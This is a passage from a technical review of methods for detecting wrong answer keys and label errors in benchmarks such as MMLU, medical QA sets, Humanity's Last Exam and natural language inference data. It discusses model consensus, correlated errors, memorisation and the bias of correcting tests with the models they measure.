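| GPT-4o | examples and reasoning | 38% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Wikipedia paragraphs | 57% | 27% | 37% |
| Claude 3 Opus | examples and reasoning | 49% | 24% | 40% |
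| Claude 3 Opus | Wikipedia paragraphs | 83% | 29% | 42% |
| Claude 3 Opus | web passages | 84% | 28% | 41% |

Claude 3 Opus achieved high recall by flagging many questions. Its recall of 84% and F1 score of 28% imply a precision of about 17%, although this is approximate because the scores seem to be averages over subjects. If 9% of the questions have errors, a program that flagged every question would have an F2 score of up to about 33%. The best result was therefore only modestly better than flagging every question.

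These models were from 2024. Their task was harder than spotting a wrong answer key because it also included judging whether a question was clear enough, which is a matter of degree.

### Twelve models against the key

A simpler approach is to have models answer the questions and look for keys that all of them disagree with. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder did this in a preprint of 1 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they tested four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the key.

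MMLU-Redux had already corrected 34 of those 69 keys. Yue and Vance judged another 29 to be wrong and left six unresolved. The key was wrong in all 63 resolved cases, so precision is at least 91%, even if all six unresolved keys are right. The models' shared answer was correct in 61 of the 63. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and the experts chose a different option for the other. The 34 earlier corrections are stronger evidence because the MMLU-Redux annotators made them without knowing what these twelve models would answer.

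One of the disputed questions is about what happens when someone in the United States buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) both fall, but the models all gave the answer that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. In the standard accounting, the purchase adds as much to consumption as it takes from net exports, so GDP doesn't change.

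When every model misses a question, their errors are stronger evidence of a wrong key if they all chose the same alternative. Scattered answers suggest a hard or unclear question more than a wrong key. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* records whether each of 71 models answered 13,868 MMLU questions according to the key, and on at least one question, none of them did. But because it records only whether each answer was right or wrong, it doesn't show whether the models all picked option B or scattered over three options.

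Requiring unanimity also missed most of the known errors. The 5,406 questions included 85 whose keys MMLU-Redux had corrected, and all the models' answers differed from the original key on only 34 of them, a recall of 40%. As with the consensus filter, one model whose answer matches a wrong key is enough to hide the error. If twelve independent models each contradicted 93% of the wrong keys, all twelve would contradict only about 42% of them. This recall covers only wrong keys. MMLU-Redux found more than 500 flawed questions in its sample, including unclear questions and questions with several correct options, which this kind of search is not designed to find.

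People miss wrong keys too. If the MMLU-Redux annotators had checked all 5,406 questions, they had overlooked 29 of the 63 wrong keys that the models exposed. The overlap between the two searches then gives a rough estimate of the total, by the method that ecologists use to count animals from two rounds of trapping:

$$\frac{85 \times 63}{34} \approx 158$$

That would be 2.9% of the questions. The estimate assumes that the second search is no more likely to find an error that the first found than one that it missed. Both searches probably find the blatant errors, in which case the true total is higher.

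### From agreement to truth

How much a unanimous objection proves depends on how often models agree on a wrong answer when the key is right. Let *e* be the share of keys that are wrong, *r* the share of wrong keys that all the models contradict with the same answer, and *s* the share of correct keys that they contradict in the same way. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{e\,r}{e\,r + (1-e)\,s}$$

On MMLU, *e* is about 2.9% by the estimate above, *r* is about 40%, and *s* is at most about 0.1%, since no more than six of the disputed keys can be correct. If the models shared a wrong answer on 1% of the correctly keyed questions, precision would fall to about 55%, and at 5% it would fall to about 19%. Yue and Vance's result therefore depends on these models rarely sharing a mistake on MMLU questions, and it may not carry over to a harder test.

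There is evidence that strong models often share mistakes on other tasks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied models that judge which of two responses is better. They counted a judgement as an error if it differed from the dataset's reference label, and measured the average correlation ρ between the errors of each pair of judges. They then converted it into an effective number of independent judges:

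$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

The correlation among six leading models (three versions of Gemini, plus GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) was 0.44 on one dataset and 0.41 on another. Under the formula, their six votes are equivalent to 1.88 and 1.96 independent votes, respectively. These figures describe how much the six votes reduce statistical uncertainty, and do not mean that two judges would do as well as six.

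Choosing models from different companies did not help much. On the first dataset, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among the three Gemini models. Adding five smaller and less accurate models doubled the effective number to 3.83, because their mistakes barely correlated with those of the leading models (0.07).

Wrong reference labels can make independent judges look dependent. Suppose two judges each make mistakes on 5% of the pairs, independently, and 3% of the reference labels are reversed. When a label is wrong, both judges usually contradict it, which counts as a shared error. Each judge then appears to be wrong on 7.7% of the pairs, and both appear to be wrong on 2.95%, which gives a correlation of 0.33 between their errors. Six such judges would seem to provide only about 2.3 independent votes by the formula.

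Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of label errors by reversing up to 10% of the labels at random, which raised the correlation only from 0.21 to 0.23. But the ten judges they tested were built from small models and averaged around 63% accuracy, so the judges' own mistakes far outnumbered the reversed labels. Label errors should have a much larger effect on judges that are right more than 90% of the time. The figure of 1.9 votes may therefore understate how independent the leading models are. Finding out by how much would require checking the labels on which they all "fail".

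The same caution applies to reports of unanimous wrong answers. In *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026), one small model, Qwen3-8B, answered each medical exam question eight times. On MedQA, which draws on the American licensing exam, the eight answers agreed with each other on 746 questions and contradicted the key on 100 of them (13.4%). On MedXpertQA, a much harder test, 79.0% of the unanimous answers contradicted the key. Some of these keys may also be wrong, though eight answers from one model are far weaker evidence of that than answers from twelve models.

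Wang and colleagues tested consensus answers by retrieving documents that might support the other options and asking the model again. Across three benchmarks, the majority answer changed in 14.0–26.5% of cases where the consensus had contradicted the key and in 3.3–5.5% of cases where it had matched. Answers that contradicted the key were less stable on average, which suggests that many of them are wrong. However, most of them did not change, so an unchanged answer does not show that the key is wrong.

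A search for wrong keys should collect each model's answer separately, because models that consult one another can converge on a wrong answer. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) compared models' answers to medical questions before and after consultation. In three comparisons, the share of questions with a unanimous wrong answer rose from 5–15% to 21–26%. The study also treated 192 questions as possible key errors because at least 90% of 27 answers gave the same option and contradicted the key. Leaving these questions out did not change the direction of any result.

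Shared instructions can also cause models to make the same errors. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four models searched company reports for certain terms of loan agreements. About one in twenty of the reports where all four found nothing did contain such a term. All 16 misses that the study examined came from rules the models shared, such as which parts of a report they read. MMLU's damaged questions could have a similar effect. If the correct option is missing from a chemistry question, every model is given the same three or four remaining options and may pick the same one.

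### When models have memorised the key

Shared misconceptions produce false alarms, whereas memorised keys hide errors, because a model may repeat a wrong answer that it has read.

Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, models matched the key about as often on flawed questions as on sound ones, or more often. They suggest that the models had learned those questions in training. But some flawed questions have two correct options, and a model can match the key on those without having seen the question before.

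There is more direct evidence that models were trained on MMLU questions. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-4 was given MMLU questions with one wrong option hidden and reproduced that option word for word 57% of the time. A wrong option is hard to guess exactly, since knowing the subject does not reveal which mistake the question's writer chose.

In their own study of 2,576 medical questions, the researchers showed each of twelve models only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of them. On average, the models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others. But this difference may arise because some questions are easier both to answer and to reconstruct. When the researchers compared different models on the same question, the link between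 reconstruction and accuracy disappeared.

Memorisation therefore does not seem to explain most of the models' success. This is only partly reassuring for error detection, which depends on the few questions with wrong keys. A model could repeat many of those wrong answers from memory even if memorisation contributed almost nothing to its overall score.

### An audit of medical answer keys

Nananukul and Kejriwal also examined answer keys that differed from their models' answers. Twelve models from six developers answered 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. On 107 of the questions, no model chose the keyed answer, and on 94 of those 107, at least eight models chose the same alternative.

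A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, then audited 612 keys: those of the 107 questions, of 445 questions on which the four best models disagreed, and of 60 random questions that all twelve had answered correctly. The procedure had several safeguards:

1. Mix the three groups, so that the auditor does not know which group a question comes from.
2. Show the auditor the question, the options and the key, but no other model's answer.
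3. Have it choose its own answer before it rates the key.
4. Send each flagged key to a second reviewer with instructions to defend it, and keep the flag only if that reviewer also rejects the key.

The second reviewer upheld 125 of the 136 flags:

| Questions | Audited | Flags upheld | Wrong or outdated key | Another answer equally defensible | Ambiguous or flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by all twelve models | 107 | 65 | 19 | 22 | 24 |
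| Best four models disagree | 445 | 60 | 6 | 15 | 39 |
| Answered correctly by all twelve | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only 25 of the 125 flagged keys were wrong or outdated. The rest belonged to questions that were ambiguous or had a second good answer. One example is the question of whether the Barthel index alone is an adequate measure of outcome for stroke patients. The key is "yes", but all twelve models answered "no".

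Agreement among the models was much weaker evidence here than on MMLU. Of the 94 questions where at least eight models agreed on another answer, the flag was upheld for 59 (63%), and the second reviewer chose the models' answer for only 45 (48%). The two studies are not directly comparable, since this one required agreement from eight models instead of twelve and included several small models.

The audit relied on models throughout, so it cannot rule out mistakes that the auditor shares with the twelve models. The second reviewer overturned only 11 flags, either because the flags were good or because both reviewers made the same mistakes. The 60 control questions help to detect an auditor that flags everything, but they are also the easiest questions. None of the 60 was flagged, yet up to about 5% of the keys to questions like these could still be flawed, or some 70 of the 1,448 that all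 the models answered correctly. If the models had memorised a wrong key, the auditor might have too. Nananukul and Kejriwal have released the flagged questions for clinicians to review.

### Correcting a test with the models it measures

If a team corrects only the answer keys that current models all contradict, the corrections favour those models, as with TACRED. Their scores rise with every correction that adopts their answer, and they still get credit for matching wrong keys that remain uncorrected.

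Take a test of 1,000 questions with 40 wrong keys. On the 960 questions with correct keys, a model answers 900 correctly. On the other 40, it gives the true answer 20 times, repeats the wrong answer in the key ten times, and gives some other wrong answer ten times. Its score depends on which keys the team corrects:

| Keys corrected | Answers marked right | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 + 10 | 91% |
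| Only the 20 where the model has the true answer | 900 + 10 + 20 | 93% |
| All 40 | 900 + 20 | 92% |

The original test understates the model's accuracy by one point, and the partly corrected test overstates it by one point, even though every correction is right. The overstatement would be larger if reviewers also accepted some of the models' shared mistakes.

In Yue and Vance's data, changing the key to the models' shared answer in the 61 cases where that answer was correct would raise all twelve models' scores by 1.1 percentage points. Their order would stay the same, but they would gain on any outside model that had answered some of those questions differently. This gain is fair where it reflects knowledge, but it becomes a bias because nobody searched equally hard for keys whose correction would favour the outside model. Chong and colleagues gave a similar warning about cleaning a benchmark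 with loss ranking.

Deleting the disputed questions has a similar effect. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that removing the 125 flagged questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. Much of the rise is automatic, because all twelve models had missed the same 65 of the 125. For a model with 86.8% accuracy, removing those 65 questions adds 1.9 points, whether or not their keys were wrong. The rise is therefore not evidence that the audit was right. The removal broke one tie but otherwise hardly changed the models' order.

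One remedy is to have reviewers check a random sample of undisputed questions alongside the disputed ones, without telling them which are which. The sample gives an estimate of how many errors are missed when only disputed questions are checked. Reviewers should also not know whether an answer comes from the key or from the models.

### HLE-Verified: checking every question

A more laborious remedy is to check the whole test. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, did this for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many fields. Outside experts judged each question's problem, answer and reference solution separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and the results helped reviewers find extreme disagreements between the models and the answer key. Internal experts made the final decision.

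They approved 668 questions without changes. For flawed but repairable questions, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, models generated more, and the internal experts settled on a final version. This produced 1,143 revised questions, not all of which necessarily had wrong keys, since the flaw could be in the problem, the answer or the reference solution.

The remaining 689 questions, more than a quarter of the test, stayed uncertain. Some would need an authoritative source or rarer expertise to resolve, and experts disagreed on others. Zhai and colleagues kept these questions as a separate group instead of forcing each into "right" or "wrong", and noted why each was uncertain and what kind of specialist might resolve it.

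Eight language models scored 7–10 percentage points higher on average on the revised test, and 30–40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer was wrong. Valid corrections should produce a large gain on those questions, because a model can match a wrong key only by chance, by memory or by making the same mistake. But corrections biased towards the models' answers would also raise scores, and models had helped to check the questions and propose repairs. The full review avoids the bias of checking only disputed keys. Finding out whether the models' suggestions swayed the experts would require a second group of experts to judge a sample of the corrected questions without seeing any model's answer.

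## Errors and legitimate disagreement in natural language inference

In natural language inference, annotators read two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. Assuming that the premise is true, they decide whether the hypothesis is true (*entailment*), false (*contradiction*) or neither (*neutral*). In one pair, the premise is "Tommy brought the picture down with terrific force on his head", and the hypothesis is "Tommy hurt his head bringing the picture down." Both entailment and neutral are reasonable labels for this pair. Three of four annotators chose entailment, because the picture hit Tommy's head, and one of the three also chose neutral, because the head could be someone else's.

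*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) called this kind of disagreement *human label variation*. It causes problems for every method that assumes one true label, because the classifier divides probability among the valid labels and the less common reading gets a high loss.

For one pair of sentences, 100 crowd workers chose entailment 72 times, neutral 25 times and contradiction three times. A classifier that predicted these shares exactly would give the three labels losses of 0.33, 1.39 and 3.51. Ranking labels by loss would correctly put "contradiction" first, since it turned out to be an error. But it would also put "neutral" ahead of most undisputed labels in the dataset, and flagging every label that differs from the classifier's top prediction would flag "neutral" too.

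### Asking annotators to judge their reasons

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, separated errors from valid variation by asking for reasons. They took 500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, a collection with 100 crowd labels per item, and used four trained annotators:

1. Each annotator labels every item, choosing more than one label if several fit, and writes a one-sentence explanation for each choice.
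2. At least a month later, all four see every label and explanation for the item without names, including their own. They judge whether each explanation makes sense for its label.
3. A label counts as an error if none of the people who chose it accepts their own explanation any more. If at least one does, the label stays.

The first round produced 1,933 explanations, and the second produced 7,732 judgments, four for each explanation. One item that kept two labels has the premise "Students of human misery can savor its underlying sadness and futility" and the hypothesis that the students "will be delighted to see how sad it truly is".

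| Label | Reason given | Writer still accepts it | Others who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | savouring implies delight | yes | 1 of 3 |
| Neutral | it is unclear whether they will be delighted | no | 2 of 3 |
| Neutral | they may be delighted or tormented | yes | 1 of 3 |
| Contradiction | "savor" means to understand, not to enjoy | no | 0 of 3 |

Entailment and neutral survive, and contradiction is an error that came from misunderstanding a word.

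Another item contains a clearer error. The premise is that some people made little effort to convert the local inhabitants, despite the Jesuit presence in Asia. The hypothesis is that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. All four annotators chose contradiction, but one also chose entailment. The explanation given for entailment was about a speaker who does not understand, and it seems to belong to a different item. All four annotators, including the one who wrote the explanation, later rejected it.

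### How many errors there are depends on who judges

Counting each label once per item, the annotators chose 878 labels in the first round. The table compares the errors under the rule above with those under a stricter alternative, in which an explanation needs the approval of at least two of the other three annotators:

| Label | Chosen | Errors, judged by the writers | Errors, judged by the others |
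|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 263 | 53 | 86 |
| Neutral | 403 | 23 | 68 |
| Contradiction | 212 | 53 | 82 |
| All | 878 | 129 (15%) | 236 (27%) |

Under the alternative rule, "entailment" would be an error in the item about human misery, because only one other annotator accepted the reason.

The main rule has its own bias towards popular labels. Writers withdrew their support from 11% of the explanations. If each explanation independently had an 11% chance of losing its writer's support, a label with one explanation would count as an error 11% of the time, but a label with three only about 0.15% of the time.

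How strict people are with themselves also matters. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, fitted a statistical model to the same data and found large differences between the four annotators. They estimate that an annotator one standard deviation less strict than average would reject about 2% of their own explanations, and one a standard deviation stricter than average would reject about 21%. These estimates are rough because they come from only four people.

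### Finding the errors automatically

Weber-Genzel and colleagues had several methods rank the 878 labels by how likely they were to be wrong, and counted as errors the labels that the writers themselves had rejected. Two methods used the training record of a small language model. One, from dataset cartography, averages the probability the model assigned to a label over the course of training. The other, metadata archaeology, compares a label's losses during training with those of labels already known to be right or wrong. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 instead estimated the probability that each explanation made sense.

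| Ranking | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.7% | 15 |
| Metadata archaeology | 17.7% | 18 |
| Average label probability | 22.8% | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.6% | 21 |
| GPT-4 | 31.3% | 46 |
| Fewest votes among 100 crowd workers | 32.5% | 35 |
| Fewest votes among the four annotators | 40.8% | 42 |
| Fewest approvals from the other annotators | 46.5% | 47 |

The comparison favours GPT-4 over the training-record methods, which were trained on only 500 items and without the explanations. It also favours the vote count among the four annotators, because the rule for errors favours popular labels.

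At most 11 of the top 100 labels in GPT-4's ranking were the only valid label for their item, so at least 43 of the false alarms were valid labels on items with more than one. Such labels make up roughly half of the whole list, so a random selection would contain about as many. GPT-4 ranked few undisputed labels in its top 100, but apparently did not filter out valid labels on disputed items. The training-record methods did worse with both kinds of label, and had 18 to 30 undisputed labels in their top 100.

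However, the signals complement each other. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels by the number of annotators who chose them and used the average label probability to break ties. This raised average precision to 50.4%, higher than any single ranking achieved.

### Noise to remove or variation to keep

Researchers disagree about what to do when annotators differ. One side treats most disagreement as a fault in the annotation process. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) argues that collecting repeated labels can largely solve the problem of mistakes, and that careful pilot work can largely solve the problem of unclear guidelines. The simplest way to handle items that remain ambiguous is to discard them as if they were mislabelled, although the paper also allows for predicting a distribution over labels. On this view, a flagged label goes to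 an adjudicator, who corrects it, writes a rule or removes the item. A rule could be that "his" refers to the subject of the sentence unless something suggests otherwise.

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue instead that preserving disagreement is an end in itself (a *Selbstzweck*), because it reflects the diversity of human values. They are mainly concerned with datasets that record which of two model answers people prefer. They cite an analysis of two such datasets that found disagreement in more than 30% of the examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to error alone. On this view, the dataset should record a *soft label*, the share of people who chose each class, much like the vote-based class probabilities in the re-annotated object detection data. A label that has a valid explanation should not be deleted just because it was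 flagged.

Xu and colleagues accept that better training and clearer guidelines can reduce errors, so the two sides differ mainly on how much disagreement would remain.

VariErr has 878 labels for 500 items, 378 more than one label per item. At least 249 of these extra labels, about two thirds, remained after the annotators had seen everyone's reasons, so this variation is hard to dismiss as carelessness. But the annotators themselves judged about a third of the extra labels to be errors, which is too many to ignore. Neither share applies to inference data in general, because VariErr's items come from ChaosNLI, which includes only items from its source on which the original annotators had disagreed.

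VariErr also doesn't test whether better guidelines would settle the remaining disagreement, because nobody rewrote them between the rounds. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), annotators tried about 50 examples and the researchers clarified the rules before five people labelled each item independently. Some disagreement persisted, but all five chose different labels in only about 1% of cases. The researchers take this as a sign that unclear guidelines were not the cause. That inference is weak, because an unclear rule can also split annotators into two groups that each apply it consistently.

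More information does not always bring agreement either. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had five people judge 225 hypotheses, first against a caption and then against the photograph it described. Disagreement fell for 63 items and rose for 85. With captions, the five were unanimous on 105 items. Their average confidence was 5.39 out of 6 on the unanimous items and 4.67 on items where they split three to two, so people on both sides of a split were fairly sure of their answers. But people can also be sure of a misreading, and this study had no second round in which they could correct one.

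Keeping every label also has a drawback. LeWiDi-2025, a competition for systems that predict how people disagree, used VariErr's first-round labels as its targets, including those that annotators later rejected. A system could therefore lose points for leaving out an error like the one in the Jesuit item. The best system had an error rate of 12.4% when predicting individual annotators' choices, compared with 34.5% for always giving the most common answer (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). Some of that success may come from predicting people's mistakes.

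### One truth or several

Chew and colleagues tested whether the VariErr annotators behave as if they were measuring one shared truth. They defined an error first as a departure from the consensus, and then as a label that its writer later rejects. On ambiguous items, the odds of an error are about nine times higher under the first definition and about a third lower under the second. The first result follows partly from the method, because they identified ambiguous items from the annotations themselves. Still, methods that flag departures from the consensus will concentrate on ambiguous items, where people are, if anything, more likely to stand by their labels.

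They also modelled the chance *P* that judge *k* accepts an explanation by writer *i* for item *j*:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + w_i + v_k + t_j + c_{ik}$$

Here α sets the overall acceptance rate, *w* is the effect of the writer, *v* that of the judge, and *t* that of the item. The term *c* measures how much more or less often a pair of people accept each other's reasoning than would be expected from their general habits. Most of the variance should come from the items if there is one truth and some items are hard, while more should come from the people and the pairs if people hold different but stable views.

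The estimated variances were 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairs and 0.02 for writers. Chew and colleagues conclude that several individual truths describe the data better than a single one, though they call this evidence, not proof. The estimates seem to support the two views more evenly than that, because items vary almost as much as judges, and differences between judges may only reflect how strict they are. The pair effect is the most direct sign of shared interpretations, but it accounts for only about a tenth of the total variance, and even that could come from two people making the same mistake.

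The same problem affects methods that don't use explanations. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical model that discounts unreliable annotators but preserves consistent differences between groups. It can filter out people who answer at random, but a group that consistently misreads an instruction looks much like a group with a different view.

### Language models that write and judge explanations

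Collecting reasons from people takes a lot of time. The two rounds of VariErr took each of the four annotators about 41 hours, or roughly 20 minutes per item for all four combined. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) replaced the people with four open language models from the Llama and Qwen families. Each model wrote explanations for every label it could justify, then scored them, and a label counted as an error if all its explanations scored below a threshold.

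Three of the four models explained all three labels for essentially every item, whereas the human annotators had used an average of 1.76 labels per item. The models also scored explanations more generously when they saw them one at a time. The larger Llama model gave its own explanations an average score of 0.85 this way, but 0.65 when it saw all of them for an item together. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence for a label unless the judge also sees the arguments for the other labels.

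The best combination reached an average precision of 26.8% in detecting the errors that people had found. This was slightly better than the average label probability, at 22.8%, and worse than GPT-4, at 31.3%, although GPT-4 had judged explanations written by people.

Zuo and colleagues also removed the suspected errors, trained small models on the remaining labels, and compared the models' predictions with the choices of the 100 crowd workers on other items. Removing the errors that people had found made one model's predictions match the crowd's choices less closely, with the divergence (zero for a perfect match) rising from 0.170 to 0.251. Removing the errors that language models had found improved the F1 score but mostly did not reduce the divergence.

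This is poor evidence that the human annotators were wrong to reject those labels. The crowd's choices contain errors too, so a model can match them better by predicting some errors. A model can also lower the divergence by spreading its probability across the labels. When the training data gave all three labels equal weight for every item, the divergence was 0.118, lower than when the model was trained on the human annotators' labels, before or after cleaning.

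### What to do with a flagged label

How to respond to a flag depends partly on the dataset's purpose. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) distinguishes *prescriptive* annotation, where everyone applies one view set out in the guidelines, from *descriptive* annotation, which records what different people think, and advises dataset creators to choose one and say which. The label "neutral" for the item about Tommy could be an error in a prescriptive dataset with a rule about pronouns, but in a descriptive dataset it correctly records how someone read the sentence. The misunderstanding of "savor" is a mistake in a prescriptive dataset, and it does not belong in a descriptive one either, because its writer disowned it.

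Reviewers can apply this distinction only if they know why someone chose the label, because people can choose the same label for different reasons. Riedler and colleagues compared 850 pairs of explanations, each pair containing one person's explanation for the caption and their explanation for the photograph. In 157 pairs, the label stayed the same but the reason changed.

Most existing datasets don't record annotators' reasons for their labels, and the original annotators are no longer available to judge them. A reviewer then has to imagine the best reason for a label and decide whether it is good enough. This is closer to the stricter rule in VariErr, under which other people rejected nearly twice as many labels as the annotators who gave them did. The reviewer may well mark valid minority readings as errors, especially after seeing that a classifier has flagged them.
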